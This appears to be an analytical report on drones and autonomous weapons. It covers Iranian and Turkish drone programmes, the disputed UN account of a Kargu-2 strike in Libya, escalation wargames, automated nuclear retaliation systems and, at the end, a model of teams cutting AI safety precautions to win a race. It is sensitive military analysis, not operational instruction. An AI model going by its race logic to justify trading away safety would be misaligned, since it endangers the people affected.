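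Nadimi reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard operates drones controlled through fibre-optic cables, with a range of about 48 kilometres, enough to cross the strait. As in Ukraine, a pilot can steer one into a moving target despite jamming, so the drone doesn't need autonomy to hit it.

Iran's most autonomous weapons may be sea mines, a much older technology than its drones. In the week before 4 December, American forces destroyed two uncrewed boats that they said were trying to lay mines in the strait. The boats followed instructions, but sea mines are autonomous in the same sense as landmines, because the ship itself sets them off.

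Nadimi expects Iran to want more AI, coordinated swarms and navigation that resists jamming when it rebuilds, and thinks Russia is most likely to help. Chinese electronics would make this affordable. So far, Iran has offset richer opponents mainly with geography and large numbers of simple drones.

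## Turkey's drone industry and its customers

Unlike Iran, which built its drones to use against richer opponents, Turkey first used its best-known drone, the Bayraktar TB2, against a much poorer one, the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), an armed group that began its insurgency against the Turkish state in 1984. Turkey also outspends Greece, its traditional rival, by more than three to one. If states turn to drones because they are poorer than their rivals, Turkey had little reason to build a drone industry.

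### From a refused sale to the TB2

In the late 2000s Turkey tried to buy armed drones from the United States to use against the PKK, but members of Congress objected and the sale never went through. Baykar, a company owned by the family of President Erdoğan's son-in-law, designed the TB2 armed drone. The first six reached the army in March 2016, according to Drone Wars UK, and by September Turkey was using them against the PKK. It has since struck Kurdish militias in northern Syria and Iraq, and both PKK militants and Kurdish civilians in at least 11 Turkish provinces.

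The TB2 flies much of its route on autopilot, but its crew finds the target and decides whether to fire, so Turkey had bet on drones and not on weapons that choose targets. The TB2 also wasn't an offset against a stronger rival, since Turkey already had jets and artillery that the PKK couldn't match. Turkey needed a way to watch rough country for hours until fighters came into the open.

Turkey's later designs include larger, more expensive aircraft and small loitering munitions. Baykar delivered the first six Akıncı drones, which are several times heavier than the TB2, in August 2021, and Turkey was using them in northern Iraq by April 2022. Baykar's jet-powered Kızılelma, an uncrewed fighter, first flew in December 2022. The Kargu-2, a loitering munition from the Turkish company STM, is a quadcopter that dives into its target and explodes. An operator can fly it by hand, or it can steer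 itself with machine vision.

### Why Turkey built its own

The refused sale explains why Turkey needed another source of armed drones, but a supplier can refuse a rich buyer too. In 2020 the United States approved the sale of armed Reapers to the wealthy United Arab Emirates (UAE), but the next administration paused the deal. By September 2022 the UAE had received 20 TB2s, according to Turkish sources.

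Turkey could also have bought Chinese drones, as Iraq and Nigeria did, but it built its own, which suggests it wanted independence from all foreign suppliers. The United States had imposed an arms embargo on Turkey after the 1974 invasion of Cyprus, and in 2019 it removed Turkey from the F-35 fighter programme for buying Russian air defences. Early TB2s still relied on Canadian cameras. Canada suspended exports of the cameras in 2020 over the drones' use in Nagorno-Karabakh, and a Turkish company then developed a replacement.

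Because its allies can't cut off its supply of drones, Turkey can also act without their consent. LSE IDEAS (2022), a foreign policy research centre in London, describes Turkey as willing to use hard power unilaterally, including drones, to keep and expand its influence in Libya and the wider region.

Exports can't have been the original reason for the programme's success, because most of them came later. Since the start of 2021, Turkey has sold armed drones to 24 countries that had none and eight that already had some. *Military Drone Proliferation Marks Destabilizing Shift in Africa's Armed Conflicts* (Allen, 2025) counts 32 Turkish agreements with African buyers, 28 of them from 2021 or later. By the start of 2021, the TB2 had been in combat for over four years.

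Price is part of the appeal. Croatia paid about $95 million for six TB2s with weapons, maintenance and training, or about $16 million each. Germany is paying €1.9 billion for eight American SeaGuardians, or nearly €240 million each. The packages differ and the SeaGuardian is a larger aircraft, but a government that mainly wants to bomb lightly armed rebels has little use for a larger one. Allen adds that African buyers want modern weapons from outside the major powers' supply chains. The TB2 is cheap compared with other aircraft, but $16 million would also buy about 450 Shaheds at $35,000 each.

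Turkey sells drones widely, including to rival states, which also limits the advantage any one customer gains. It has supplied Morocco, and Morocco's rival Algeria reportedly ordered six Aksungur drones in 2022. The UAE became a customer after flying Chinese drones against Turkish ones in Libya.

Prestige is the hardest motive to isolate. It would fit the cross-country finding that status-seeking states are more likely to pursue armed drones, and a national aircraft designed by the president's relatives has obvious political uses. But Turkey had its drones in combat within six months of delivery, which a programme for show wouldn't require. Prestige may better explain why some customers bought them. Qatar's TB2s, ordered in 2018, have so far appeared only in videos of exercises.

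Turkey first used the TB2 in war against the PKK. Russia could be counted as the stronger rival the hypothesis requires, since it spends over six times as much as Turkey and the two backed opposite sides in Syria and Libya, but that would mean choosing the rival after the fact to fit the hypothesis.

### What the UN panel wrote about the Kargu-2

In 2019 General Khalifa Haftar's forces attacked Tripoli, the seat of Libya's internationally recognised government. Russia, Egypt and the UAE supported Haftar, and Turkey supported the government, which began a counter-offensive on 27 March 2020. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitors the arms embargo, reported on the fighting.

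The Panel wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", along with other loitering munitions, hunted down supply convoys and retreating troops. It added that the autonomous systems were programmed to attack without a data link to their operator, in effect a "fire, forget and find" capability.

The Panel gave no date, place or death toll for any Kargu-2 strike. Its use of the word "or" leaves unclear which weapon made which attack. A munition that can attack without a data link may also still have had one. The Panel based its account of the fighting on confidential military sources, UN reporting, published studies and social media, but cited no specific source for the sentence about programming. Its annex on the Kargu-2 is a single infographic.

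The Panel's description could fit two kinds of weapon. One has terminal guidance and needs no link once an operator has picked the target. The other searches for its own target after launch, and the word "find" suggests that the Panel meant this kind. UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* makes the same distinction and concludes that nobody can tell from the report whether the Kargu-2 searched for its own target.

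The story took almost three months to spread. UNIDIR credits the first reports to the journalist David Hambling and the analyst Zachary Kallenborn. Kallenborn wrote that if anyone died in an autonomous attack, it would probably be the first known case of AI-based autonomous weapons killing people. Other coverage tended to drop the condition. Axios published *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) on 29 May. Three days later WRVO (2021), an American public radio station, carried a report that such a drone had first been used in war in a March 2020 skirmish, though it noted that the Panel hadn't explicitly said anyone was killed. The counter-offensive began that month, but the Panel didn't date the Kargu-2's part in it.

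Even a sceptical article from The Verge, reprinted in Rešlová's legal case study *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, introduced an error. It pointed out most of the gaps in the evidence but reported that Haftar's forces suffered "significant casualties" from the attacks. In the Panel's text, those words describe losses of Pantsir air-defence systems, which are vehicles carrying missiles and guns.

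Turkey denied the story. İsmail Demir, then head of its defence procurement agency, said in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* that a clear procedure governs the final order to strike. Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reports that STM also denied that the Kargu-2 attacks autonomously. But STM's marketing advertised machine-learning algorithms for use against vehicles and people. Companies have reasons to overstate a product's abilities in marketing and to understate them after a UN report, so neither statement is strong evidence of what the drone can do.

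Kallenborn pointed out that a Kargu-2 looks the same to an observer whether or not a person is controlling it. Taking one apart would reveal more, as it did with Russia's V2U, but nobody seems to have published an examination of a Kargu-2 from Libya. Israel's Harpy had been able to select radars as targets for decades, so the Libyan case could at most be the first in which AI software chose people or vehicles.

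If the attack happened as the headlines reported, it used a weapon made by Turkey, which was far richer than Haftar's army, though Haftar had wealthy backers too. UNIDIR expected the first users of lethal autonomous weapons to be those willing to try highly imperfect ones, rather than the rich, cautious states that lead in developing them. That prediction is about tolerance for error, which a state can have at any level of wealth.

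### Azerbaijan was the richer side

On 27 September 2020 Azerbaijan went to war to retake Nagorno-Karabakh, a region that other countries recognise as Azerbaijani but that Armenians had controlled since a war in the early 1990s. It won in 44 days, and videos of its drones destroying tanks persuaded many people that cheap drones let small countries win wars.

Azerbaijan was the stronger side in its 2020 war with Armenia. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) cites SIPRI figures that put Armenia slightly ahead in 2000, with $152 million of military spending against Azerbaijan's $141 million. Two decades of economic growth and gas income then put Azerbaijan well ahead. In 2020 it spent $2.2 billion, about 3.4 times Armenia's $638 million. Azerbaijan also had Turkish advisers, jammers and, by some accounts, Turkish commanders overseeing the drone campaign.

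Azerbaijan combined its drones with decoys, missiles and radar jamming. It had converted about 60 old An-2 propeller planes to fly by remote control, and sent some of them towards Armenian positions as bait. When Armenian crews switched on their radars to track the planes, they revealed their own positions. Loitering munitions and missiles that home in on radar then hit the air defences, while Turkish equipment jammed the radars still working. After that, TB2s could attack troops and vehicles at little risk. Many of Armenia's missile systems dated from the 1960s and 1970s, and some couldn't reach the TB2's altitude. Observers could identify only two TB2s that Armenia had shot down.

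Azerbaijan's arsenal included about 230 Israeli loitering munitions of three types, and Calcara and colleagues say it also used the Harpy. Azerbaijan, the richer side, therefore had weapons with more autonomy as well as better drones.

If weaker states bet on autonomous weapons to offset stronger rivals, Armenia should have bet on drones. The gap in resources between it and Azerbaijan had grown for years, and the two had fought before. Yet Armenia had only a modest fleet, mostly small reconnaissance drones, and turned to ballistic missiles as a last resort. Perhaps it lacked suppliers, or spent what money it had on keeping old equipment running.

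Drones were also absent from the most important battle, for the city of Shusha, because of fog. About 400 Azerbaijani special forces soldiers walked for five days through forests and ravines to reach the city, where some 2,000 Armenian troops were waiting with tanks. The attackers fought through the streets with rockets and anti-tank missiles. Armenia surrendered soon after the city fell.

### Governments against rebels

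Most of Turkey's African customers face rebels, not richer states. Ethiopia is the most striking success. In 2021 forces from the northern region of Tigray advanced to within 200 kilometres of the capital, Addis Ababa. The government struck back with Turkish, Chinese, Iranian and Emirati drones, while the rebels had no drones and little air defence. By 2022 its army had surrounded the Tigrayan capital, and a ceasefire followed. The government had far more resources than the rebels but had been losing, so it was closer to the leaders in Goemans and Fey's model, who take risks when a war goes badly, than to a poor state facing a rich one. Because the government used drones from four countries, nobody can say how much the Turkish ones contributed.

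Burkina Faso has had less success. Turkey delivered five TB2s in the spring of 2022, and that August the army admitted that air strikes had killed up to 37 civilians. Survivors blamed drones. By 2024 the country had Akıncıs too, but it was still striking insurgents after fresh attacks in February 2026. Allen says this is because guerrillas spread out and hide among civilians, and because a drone can't hold territory. The rebels have also begun to use drones. In February 2025 a jihadist group reportedly used FPV drones to drop bombs made from plastic bottles on army positions at Djibo.

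Drones don't reliably win civil wars, though whether they shorten them is a separate question. Most buyers also don't use them much. At least 31 African countries have acquired military drones, but six account for 93 per cent of the recorded strikes.

### Do these drones change who wins?

Calcara and colleagues tested whether drones like the TB2 favour the attacker, help the weaker side and make close combat unnecessary. They found support for none of these claims in Libya, Syria or Nagorno-Karabakh. They argue that radar and guided missiles have made the air extremely dangerous since the 1960s. Each side has to find the other while staying hidden, and a drone can do neither for long without jammers, other sensors and skilled crews.

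The war in Libya came close to an experiment on how TB2s perform with and without supporting systems. Turkey sent the Tripoli government twelve TB2s between May and July 2019, but Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems destroyed so many that drone operations stopped. From November, Turkey added Hawk anti-aircraft missiles and its Koral jamming system. TB2s could then fly and strike, and by June 2020 Haftar's forces had withdrawn from around Tripoli.

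This shows that TB2s weren't enough, but it can't show they were unnecessary. The crash records that Calcara and colleagues cite put TB2 losses at up to six in 2019 and sixteen in the first half of 2020, so most of the government's losses came while it was winning. An air force that lost sixteen crewed jets would also have lost pilots, so high losses are weaker evidence against drones than against crewed aircraft.

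The UN Panel called Turkey's technology as a whole a decisive element in Haftar's defeat, while Allen calls the TB2 decisive but also credits air defences and jamming. They differ largely over how to divide credit among weapons that worked only in combination. Calcara and colleagues' second claim, about the weaker side, has a similar difficulty. The Tripoli government was the weaker side until Turkey, which also supplied the drones, intervened and made it stronger.

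Their account of Syria is more persuasive. Early in 2020 Turkey used about 20 drones against the Syrian army around Idlib, near the Turkish border, and found soldiers partly by hacking their phones. When the Syrians stopped using phones and sent messages on paper, Turkey abruptly lost its advantage because the same drones had less to find.

TB2s first faced a much stronger military for a sustained period in Ukraine, and they largely disappeared within months. Observers have verified at least eight losses but disagree about whether Russia shot down the rest or Ukraine is holding them back. In *Air Defense and the Limits of Drone Technology* (July 2022), Calcara and colleagues took the early experience in Ukraine as further evidence that such aircraft are vulnerable.

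Later events in Ukraine challenge the broader claim in the title of Calcara and colleagues' study, which covered large reusable drones, because small FPV and one-way attack drones now carry out most strikes there. SIPRI's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles* calls the rapid development of armed drones a "game-changing trend". Pettyjohn (2024), in *Drones are Transforming the Battlefield in Ukraine But in an Evolutionary Fashion*, still sides with the sceptics after two years of small drone use, and argues that these drones won't determine who wins. *The drone revolution* adopts Calcara and colleagues' division of analysts into proponents and sceptics, but notes that it leaves little room for combining the two views and calls for theories that pay more attention to politics.

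The theory of hiding and finding holds up better than the paper's title after the shift from TB2s to FPV drones. Jamming, fibre-optic cables and terminal guidance are part of the same contest, but each drone costs a few hundred dollars instead of several million. The lower price matters a great deal to a weaker state, because it can lose hundreds of FPV drones to enemy defences and keep fighting, which Ukraine could not do with 36 TB2s.

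The TB2 has worked best for the side that already controlled the air or could borrow the means to control it. Poland, which is poorer than Russia, signed a contract for 24 TB2s in June 2021. The purchase fits the hypothesis, but in a war with Russia the aircraft would face the kind of air defences that Ukraine's TB2s met eight months later.

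## Wargames, experiments and incidents on escalation

A weaker state's bet on drones can change how conflicts begin and spread, whether or not it helps that state win. A conflict escalates when one side uses more violent methods or the fighting reaches more places. Autonomy could make governments more willing to use force, make fighting harder to control, or tempt a nuclear power to automate part of its retaliation. Much of the evidence comes from wargames, and most of it concerns uncrewed aircraft rather than software that makes decisions.

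### When nobody is on board

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia did not visibly retaliate. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) tested whether the absence of a crew could explain such a difference.

Twenty-eight people with American military experience played in seven teams. Each team acted as a planning staff and had 30 minutes to recommend a response after the fictional state of Katunia shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. Four teams read that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone. The other three read that it was a crewed plane and that all four people on board had died.

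All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and two of them also sent forces into Katunia to recover the bodies. None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended strikes. They proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force. Their members joked about the loss, and one team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." They still worried that doing nothing would invite further attacks.

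Seven games is a very small sample, but if the same three teams would have chosen strikes whatever the type of aircraft, random assignment would have put all three in the crewed group only once in 35 times. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers, who chose among five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. They again preferred milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived.

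These results show how officers of a very rich state might react, and Lin-Greenberg left the effect of relative military strength to future research. A weaker state with a small fleet might be less restrained, because each lost drone removes a larger share of its military capability. By that reasoning, a state with a dozen large drones should react more strongly to losing one than a state with a million small ones.

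Restraint after a loss may also encourage the incidents that cause it. In another of Lin-Greenberg's games, players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones than its crewed aircraft. The government that sends drones also risks less by sending them. Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, an account of a talk on Lin-Greenberg's later book, describes the expected result as more frequent confrontations that are generally less intense. Whether that makes a large war more likely depends on two quantities:

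expected large wars = number of confrontations × chance that each one grows

If drones tripled the number of confrontations and halved the chance that each one grew into a large war, the expected number of large wars would rise by half. If they doubled the number of confrontations and cut that chance by two-thirds, the expected number of large wars would fall by a third. Nobody has measured either quantity well enough to say which case is closer to reality.

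Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, expect the first effect to dominate. They assume, for the sake of argument, that autonomous weapons obey the laws of war and kill no more civilians than human soldiers do. Even then, they argue, a government that loses fewer of its own people faces less political backlash for attacking. Between equal powers, they expect more small clashes that could grow. When a strong state attacks a weak one, they expect less opposition within the strong state, and think the weak one may turn to terrorism or assassination because it has few enemy soldiers to fight.

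This argument about incentives is plausible, but it is not based on a count of wars. It depends mainly on keeping soldiers away from the front, which remotely controlled weapons can also do. Autonomy would add to the effect by letting a government fight with fewer operators as well.

### Equal and unequal rivals

A threat is more convincing if carrying it out would require little sacrifice, or if the side making it has already made a sacrifice that a bluffer would avoid. A strong state that wants to protect a distant ally often stations a small force there, which strategists call a tripwire. The force may be too weak to stop an invasion, but its soldiers' deaths would push their government into the war.

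*Autonomous Weapons And Coercive Threats*, a theoretical article, argues that uncrewed weapons change coercive threats mostly between unequal states. A much stronger state can threaten a weak one without putting troops at risk as a tripwire, because it could carry out the threat with little loss to itself. The weapons amplify the existing gap in power. Two states that can badly damage each other gain much less. War would still be terrible for both, so they would still have to put people at risk to show they were serious.

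If this is right, autonomous weapons are more useful to a strong state than to the weak one it threatens. But the article distinguishes its cases by the damage each side can do, which doesn't always depend on its budget. Iran has a tiny fraction of the American budget, yet it stopped most commercial shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. A poor state that can do that much damage is riskier to threaten. An arsenal of simple drones could therefore move a weaker state closer to the case where both sides can do equal damage, although Iran's arsenal did not deter the attacks of 2025 and 2026.

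Civil wars are usually unequal too, since rebels tend to start with less money and fewer weapons than the government. Schwartz, Chin and Bartos (2025), in *How Drones Make Civil Wars Worse*, argue that drones make such wars easier to start, more attractive to outside powers and slower to end. They cite figures showing that 91 armed groups launched drone attacks in 2023, up from six in 2018. A commercial drone costs from a few hundred to a few thousand dollars, while a military helicopter costs several million. One rebel engineer in Myanmar builds drones in a cave from 3D-printed parts and pieces of Chinese commercial models.

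Schwartz and colleagues' main example of a longer war is Sudan, where the army at first had the only aircraft. The UAE then supplied Chinese-made drones to the rebel Rapid Support Forces, they write, while Iran and Egypt supplied the army. Drones made the two sides more equal, so neither could win quickly. In Ethiopia, by contrast, drones strengthened the government, and Schwartz and colleagues think this arguably made it less willing to negotiate.

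Drones did not lead to a stalemate in every case. In the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, Rwandan drone strikes helped the M23 rebels capture two large cities early in 2025, which is closer to a rapid victory. Schwartz and colleagues accept that drones can speed up a war if only one side has many of them or the other lacks air defences. They support their argument with examples rather than a statistical test, so some of the wars they describe might have lasted just as long without drones. Foreign patrons also matter in most of these cases, and they can send rifles and money as well as drones. None of the cases depends on weapons that choose their own targets.

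### Games about speed and artificial intelligence

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a wargame by RAND, an American research institute, that comes closer to testing autonomy itself. Players could choose how autonomous their weapons were, and they used these settings to signal their commitment. The speed of the autonomous systems then led to inadvertent escalation, in which a state deliberately takes an action without realising that it crosses its rival's limit.

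Settings work poorly as signals because a rival can watch a warship leave port but can't see a change in its software. Wong and colleagues also expect machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate. If a patrol boat turns away to show restraint, a person may recognise the gesture, but software trained to recognise patrol boats may only identify a target.

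RAND's players also suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, which fits the theory that equal rivals still have to put people at risk. But a single game can show only that machine speed could cause escalation. It cannot measure how often that would happen or compare equal rivals with unequal ones.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games from early 2023 that were better suited to comparisons because they were randomised. The players had at least ten years of national security experience, and different groups received different information about how far a rival great power had built AI into its national security system. The balance of AI capability did not seem likely to change how players judged the risk of escalation. Of all these games, this experiment comes closest to testing an unequal pair, but the rivals were unequal in AI rather than money, and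 both were nuclear powers.

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), 107 national security experts played a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and large language models then simulated the players. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but differed significantly on particular actions. The experiment is relevant to a government that asks such a model for advice, but it provides little evidence about how a drone would behave after losing its radio link.

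Small accidents between uncrewed craft are a more immediate risk. Breaking Defense reports on a tabletop game about the Pacific, where both the United States and China plan to deploy large numbers of uncrewed aircraft, boats and submarines. The expert players concluded that the United States should lead on rules for avoiding collisions even if China did not agree to them. They worried that a collision nobody had ordered could inflame a dispute between two powers that both wanted to avoid war.

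### Iran's strikes on its neighbours

In March 2026 Iran answered the American and Israeli attack partly by striking countries that had not joined it. Many of them hosted American forces, so Iran could regard their territory as part of the American war effort. But it didn't only target bases. CSIS lists attempts to hit the Ras Tanura refinery in Saudi Arabia and strikes on ports in Oman. Although Qatar was mediating between Washington and Tehran, Iran repeatedly attacked the American air base there and nearby civilian aviation facilities. On 5 March a drone struck Nakhchivan, a part of Azerbaijan that borders Iran.

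Iran's leaders chose to widen the war, and software had very little to do with the choice. The Shaheds flew to coordinates that people had entered. Iran could also have attacked its neighbours without drones, since most of the weapons it fired at Qatar were missiles.

Drones let Iran attack on a larger scale, because they made up most of its strikes on the Gulf states. Without them, Iran would have had to spread its missiles across all its targets or use up its stock faster. Cheap drones therefore made the wider war easier to sustain, although they did not cause it.

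Lin-Greenberg's finding about restraint doesn't apply well to attacks by one-way drones. In the wargame, the side deciding how to respond had lost a drone but no people. A one-way attack drone is meant to be lost, and the response comes from the side it attacks. If the attack kills people in a refinery fire, their government has little reason to care that the attacker risked no pilot.

### Three American jets over Kuwait

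That same week, Kuwaiti air defences mistook three American F-15E fighters for hostile aircraft and shot them down. The mistake did not start a new conflict because Kuwait and the United States were on the same side, but shooting down a neutral country's aircraft could have.

CSIS cites the incident as an example of how hard it is to follow what is happening in a sky full of drones. A crew that examines unidentified objects one at a time has six minutes for each if ten approach in an hour, but only 36 seconds if a hundred do. Remote-controlled drones and simple missiles take up the defenders' time just as well as autonomous weapons do.

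Automation on the defending side could make the problem better or worse. Good software would identify friendly aircraft faster than a tired crew, but people may trust it too much, which psychologists call automation bias. At the start of the Iraq war in 2003, American Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019), the crews made the final decision to fire both times but trusted incorrect signals from their automated radar. Army investigators found that the Patriot units had a culture of not questioning the system.

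Something similar may have happened in Kuwait, but CSIS's account gives no evidence that software misidentified the jets or that a crew deferred to it. Based on that account, the large number of incoming weapons is the better explanation. A weaker state could therefore cause dangerous mistakes on the other side even if its own weapons had no autonomy.

### Ukraine's strike on Russian bombers

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with small drones that its security service had smuggled into Russia on lorries. One of the bases was in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Ukraine said that it had used 117 drones and hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that about 20 aircraft were hit and around ten of those destroyed. The aircraft included bombers that could carry nuclear weapons. Russia had been using some of these bombers to launch cruise missiles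 at Ukraine.

The strike could have been very dangerous. Russia's nuclear doctrine, revised the previous November, could justify nuclear use after an attack that disrupted its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Russia instead responded with large conventional missile and drone attacks on Ukrainian cities. It had lost some bombers but could still have retaliated with nuclear missiles from silos, mobile launchers and submarines. Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, could not have followed up with a disarming attack.

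Autonomy played a supporting part in the attack. President Zelensky said that each drone had its own pilot. The security service said that when some drones lost their signal, software flew them along a route planned in advance. The software made the attack more reliable, but lorries got the drones past Russia's air defences, and people chose which bombers to hit. With better software, an attacker might not need a pilot for each drone, which would make a much larger strike of this kind easier to organise. If the attacker were a nuclear power, the victim would have to consider whether the drones were the start of a disarming strike.

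### Why an insecure nuclear power might automate

Nuclear deterrence depends on a second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate. Horowitz and colleagues argue that the less a state trusts this ability, the more willing it will be to accept the risks of automation. Leaders who are confident that their submarines would survive have time to check a warning, but leaders who think one strike could destroy their whole arsenal or kill everyone authorised to use it have only minutes.

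A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that a warning has a probability p of being real. If leaders wait and the attack is real, they lose W, the part of their ability to retaliate that the attack destroys. If they launch and the warning is false, they have started a nuclear war by mistake, at a cost of C. Launching looks better than waiting only if

p × W > (1 − p) × C

which means

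p > C ÷ (C + W)

A state with a secure arsenal loses little by waiting (its W is close to zero), so it should wait unless it is almost certain that it is under attack. The threshold for launching falls to 80 per cent if leaders consider losing their arsenal a quarter as bad as a mistaken war, and to 50 per cent if they consider the two equally bad. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought there was about an even chance that they were real, and he correctly reported a malfunction.

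Fear can also distort the output of a state's warning software. Horowitz and colleagues describe VRYAN, a Soviet program meant to warn leaders when the United States was close to decisive superiority. Intelligence officers tended to submit information that matched what their leaders already believed, so the program reinforced the leaders' fears. More recently, Chinese officials have feared missing a real attack more than a false alarm, partly because they doubt their own warning systems.

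The best-known attempt to automate retaliation is the Soviet system Perimeter, also called "Dead Hand". Accounts differ on how it worked and whether the Soviet Union fully deployed it. According to former Soviet officers, leaders would turn it on in a crisis. Sensors would then look for the light, radiation, shaking and air pressure of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If the system detected them, it would check for contact with the General Staff. If no order to stop came within a set period of between 15 minutes and an hour, it would pass launch authority to officers in a protected bunker. They could send up rockets that would transmit launch codes to the missile silos.

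Perimeter therefore automated the transfer of authority but left the final decision to a person. The Soviet Union also kept it secret, which suggests that it was not meant mainly to frighten an enemy. Former officers said its real purpose was to reassure Soviet leaders. Leaders who knew that retaliation would follow even after their deaths would feel less pressure to launch on an ambiguous warning. Automation may have made them less likely to decide hastily, while increasing the harm that a fault in the system could do.

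Poseidon is meant to address the same fear. President Putin described it in 2018 as an uncrewed underwater vehicle that would carry a very large nuclear weapon. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, calls it more a torpedo than a platform and notes disagreement over whether it exists, though Putin announced a successful test in October 2025. In theory, it could wait for years near an enemy's coast, which would make it hard to destroy in a first strike. But nobody on board could correct a fault or refuse a mistaken order. It would travel and hide autonomously, while Russian leaders would presumably still decide whether to use it.

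The United States has made the opposite choice for its new B-21 bomber, which will have a crew for nuclear missions. This fits the theory that states with more secure arsenals take fewer risks with autonomy. It does not show that poorer states take more risks, because a poorer nuclear power with a few quiet submarines may feel more secure than a richer one whose missiles all sit in known silos.

Drones and AI could make arsenals less secure by finding mobile launchers and submarines. Horowitz doubts that this will be easy, since an attacker would have to track every launcher at once and hit each before it moved. If a country had 50 launchers and the attacker had an independent 90 per cent chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying all of them would be about 0.5 per cent. Even with a 99 per cent chance for each launcher, at least one would survive about four times in ten. But a state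 may automate because it fears such an attack, even if the attacker would never risk it.

### Would an automated threat work?

A state with weaker conventional forces might also automate to frighten a stronger rival. A leader who threatens nuclear war may not be believed, because carrying out the threat would be suicidal. A threat to let a computer decide could be more convincing, because a computer has no fear of dying. This is usually compared to a game of chicken in which a driver wins by throwing the steering wheel out of the window, since that driver can no longer swerve.

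In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested how British Members of Parliament and two samples of the British public respond to nuclear threats. Participants imagined that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and had vaguely warned NATO not to attack its forces there. They then read a version in which Putin explicitly threatened a nuclear strike on Britain and other European countries. In half of the explicit versions, Putin himself would decide whether to launch. In the other half, an AI system would launch automatically if it detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft.

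Participants found the explicit threats more credible than the vague one and were more willing to give in to them. All three samples provided some evidence that automation made a threat more credible or effective, but the results were inconsistent. Members of the public, but not Members of Parliament, also thought an accident more likely with the automated system. Automated threats increased the public's support for military spending compared with the vague warning, so a state that used them might end up facing a stronger opponent.

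This experiment is more relevant to weaker states than most of the wargames, because NATO far outspends Russia. Its scenario also made the threat unusually easy to believe, since participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the automated system was on. In a real crisis, software is hard to show to an opponent. Horowitz and colleagues wrote in their earlier study that a state might tear out the steering wheel and be unable to throw it out of the window. It would then give up control without gaining any influence over its rival.

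### Could better conventional defence reduce the danger?

A weaker state with good conventional weapons might instead need nuclear ones less. Horowitz and colleagues warn that if automation gives one side a large conventional advantage, the other may rely more on nuclear weapons. By the same logic, cheap drones that helped the weaker side stop an invasion would give it less reason to threaten nuclear use. The United States made a similar move in Europe when it added precision weapons to the nuclear threats Eisenhower had relied on.

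Pakistan could in principle benefit in the same way. It relies on nuclear weapons partly to deter an invasion by India's larger army. If drones could destroy enough tanks near the border, Pakistan would have more time before it had to consider a nuclear strike. But India could also buy the drones and use them to look for Pakistan's missile launchers. The benefit would last only while the weapons helped the defender more than the attacker.

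Russia's recent behaviour gives the argument little support. In 2024 it widened the circumstances in which it might use nuclear weapons while its drone production was growing quickly, which shows that a state can build a large drone force and rely more on nuclear threats at the same time. This doesn't refute the argument, because Russia was also trying to discourage the West from arming Ukraine, and it might have issued more threats with fewer drones.

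The argument is stronger for states that have no nuclear weapons and depend on an ally's. During the Cold War, President de Gaulle of France doubted that the United States would "trade New York for Paris". An Estonian drone force that could slow a Russian advance by itself would give Estonia's allies more time to send conventional help before Putin's threats forced them to decide how much to risk for Estonia.

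## Testing, human control and votes on international rules

A weapon that selects its own targets can mistake a bus for an army lorry. Armies reduce this risk by testing weapons before use and by keeping human control, which means that a person can decide on, supervise or stop the use of force. Both precautions take time, and a state that fears defeat may think it doesn't have enough. One might therefore expect weaker states to accept lower safety standards than their stronger rivals do.

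### Cutting corners to win a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. They note that the model also suits other races in which finishing first brings a large advantage. Chance gives each team a capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ. The team then chooses its level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so

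score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins. Its project then succeeds with probability s and ends in disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that there are n teams and that nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. All the teams then choose the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. The cost is the extra risk of disaster, ε, multiplied by the 1 ÷ n chance that the team would have won anyway. Gain and cost balance when

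(s × e) ÷ µ = 1 ÷ n

s = µ ÷ (e × n)

When two bitter rivals (e = 1) compete and µ is 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5. A weak team chooses the same level as a strong one, because no team knows that it is weak.

If each team knows only its own capability, its best choice becomes

s = c ÷ (en − e + 1)

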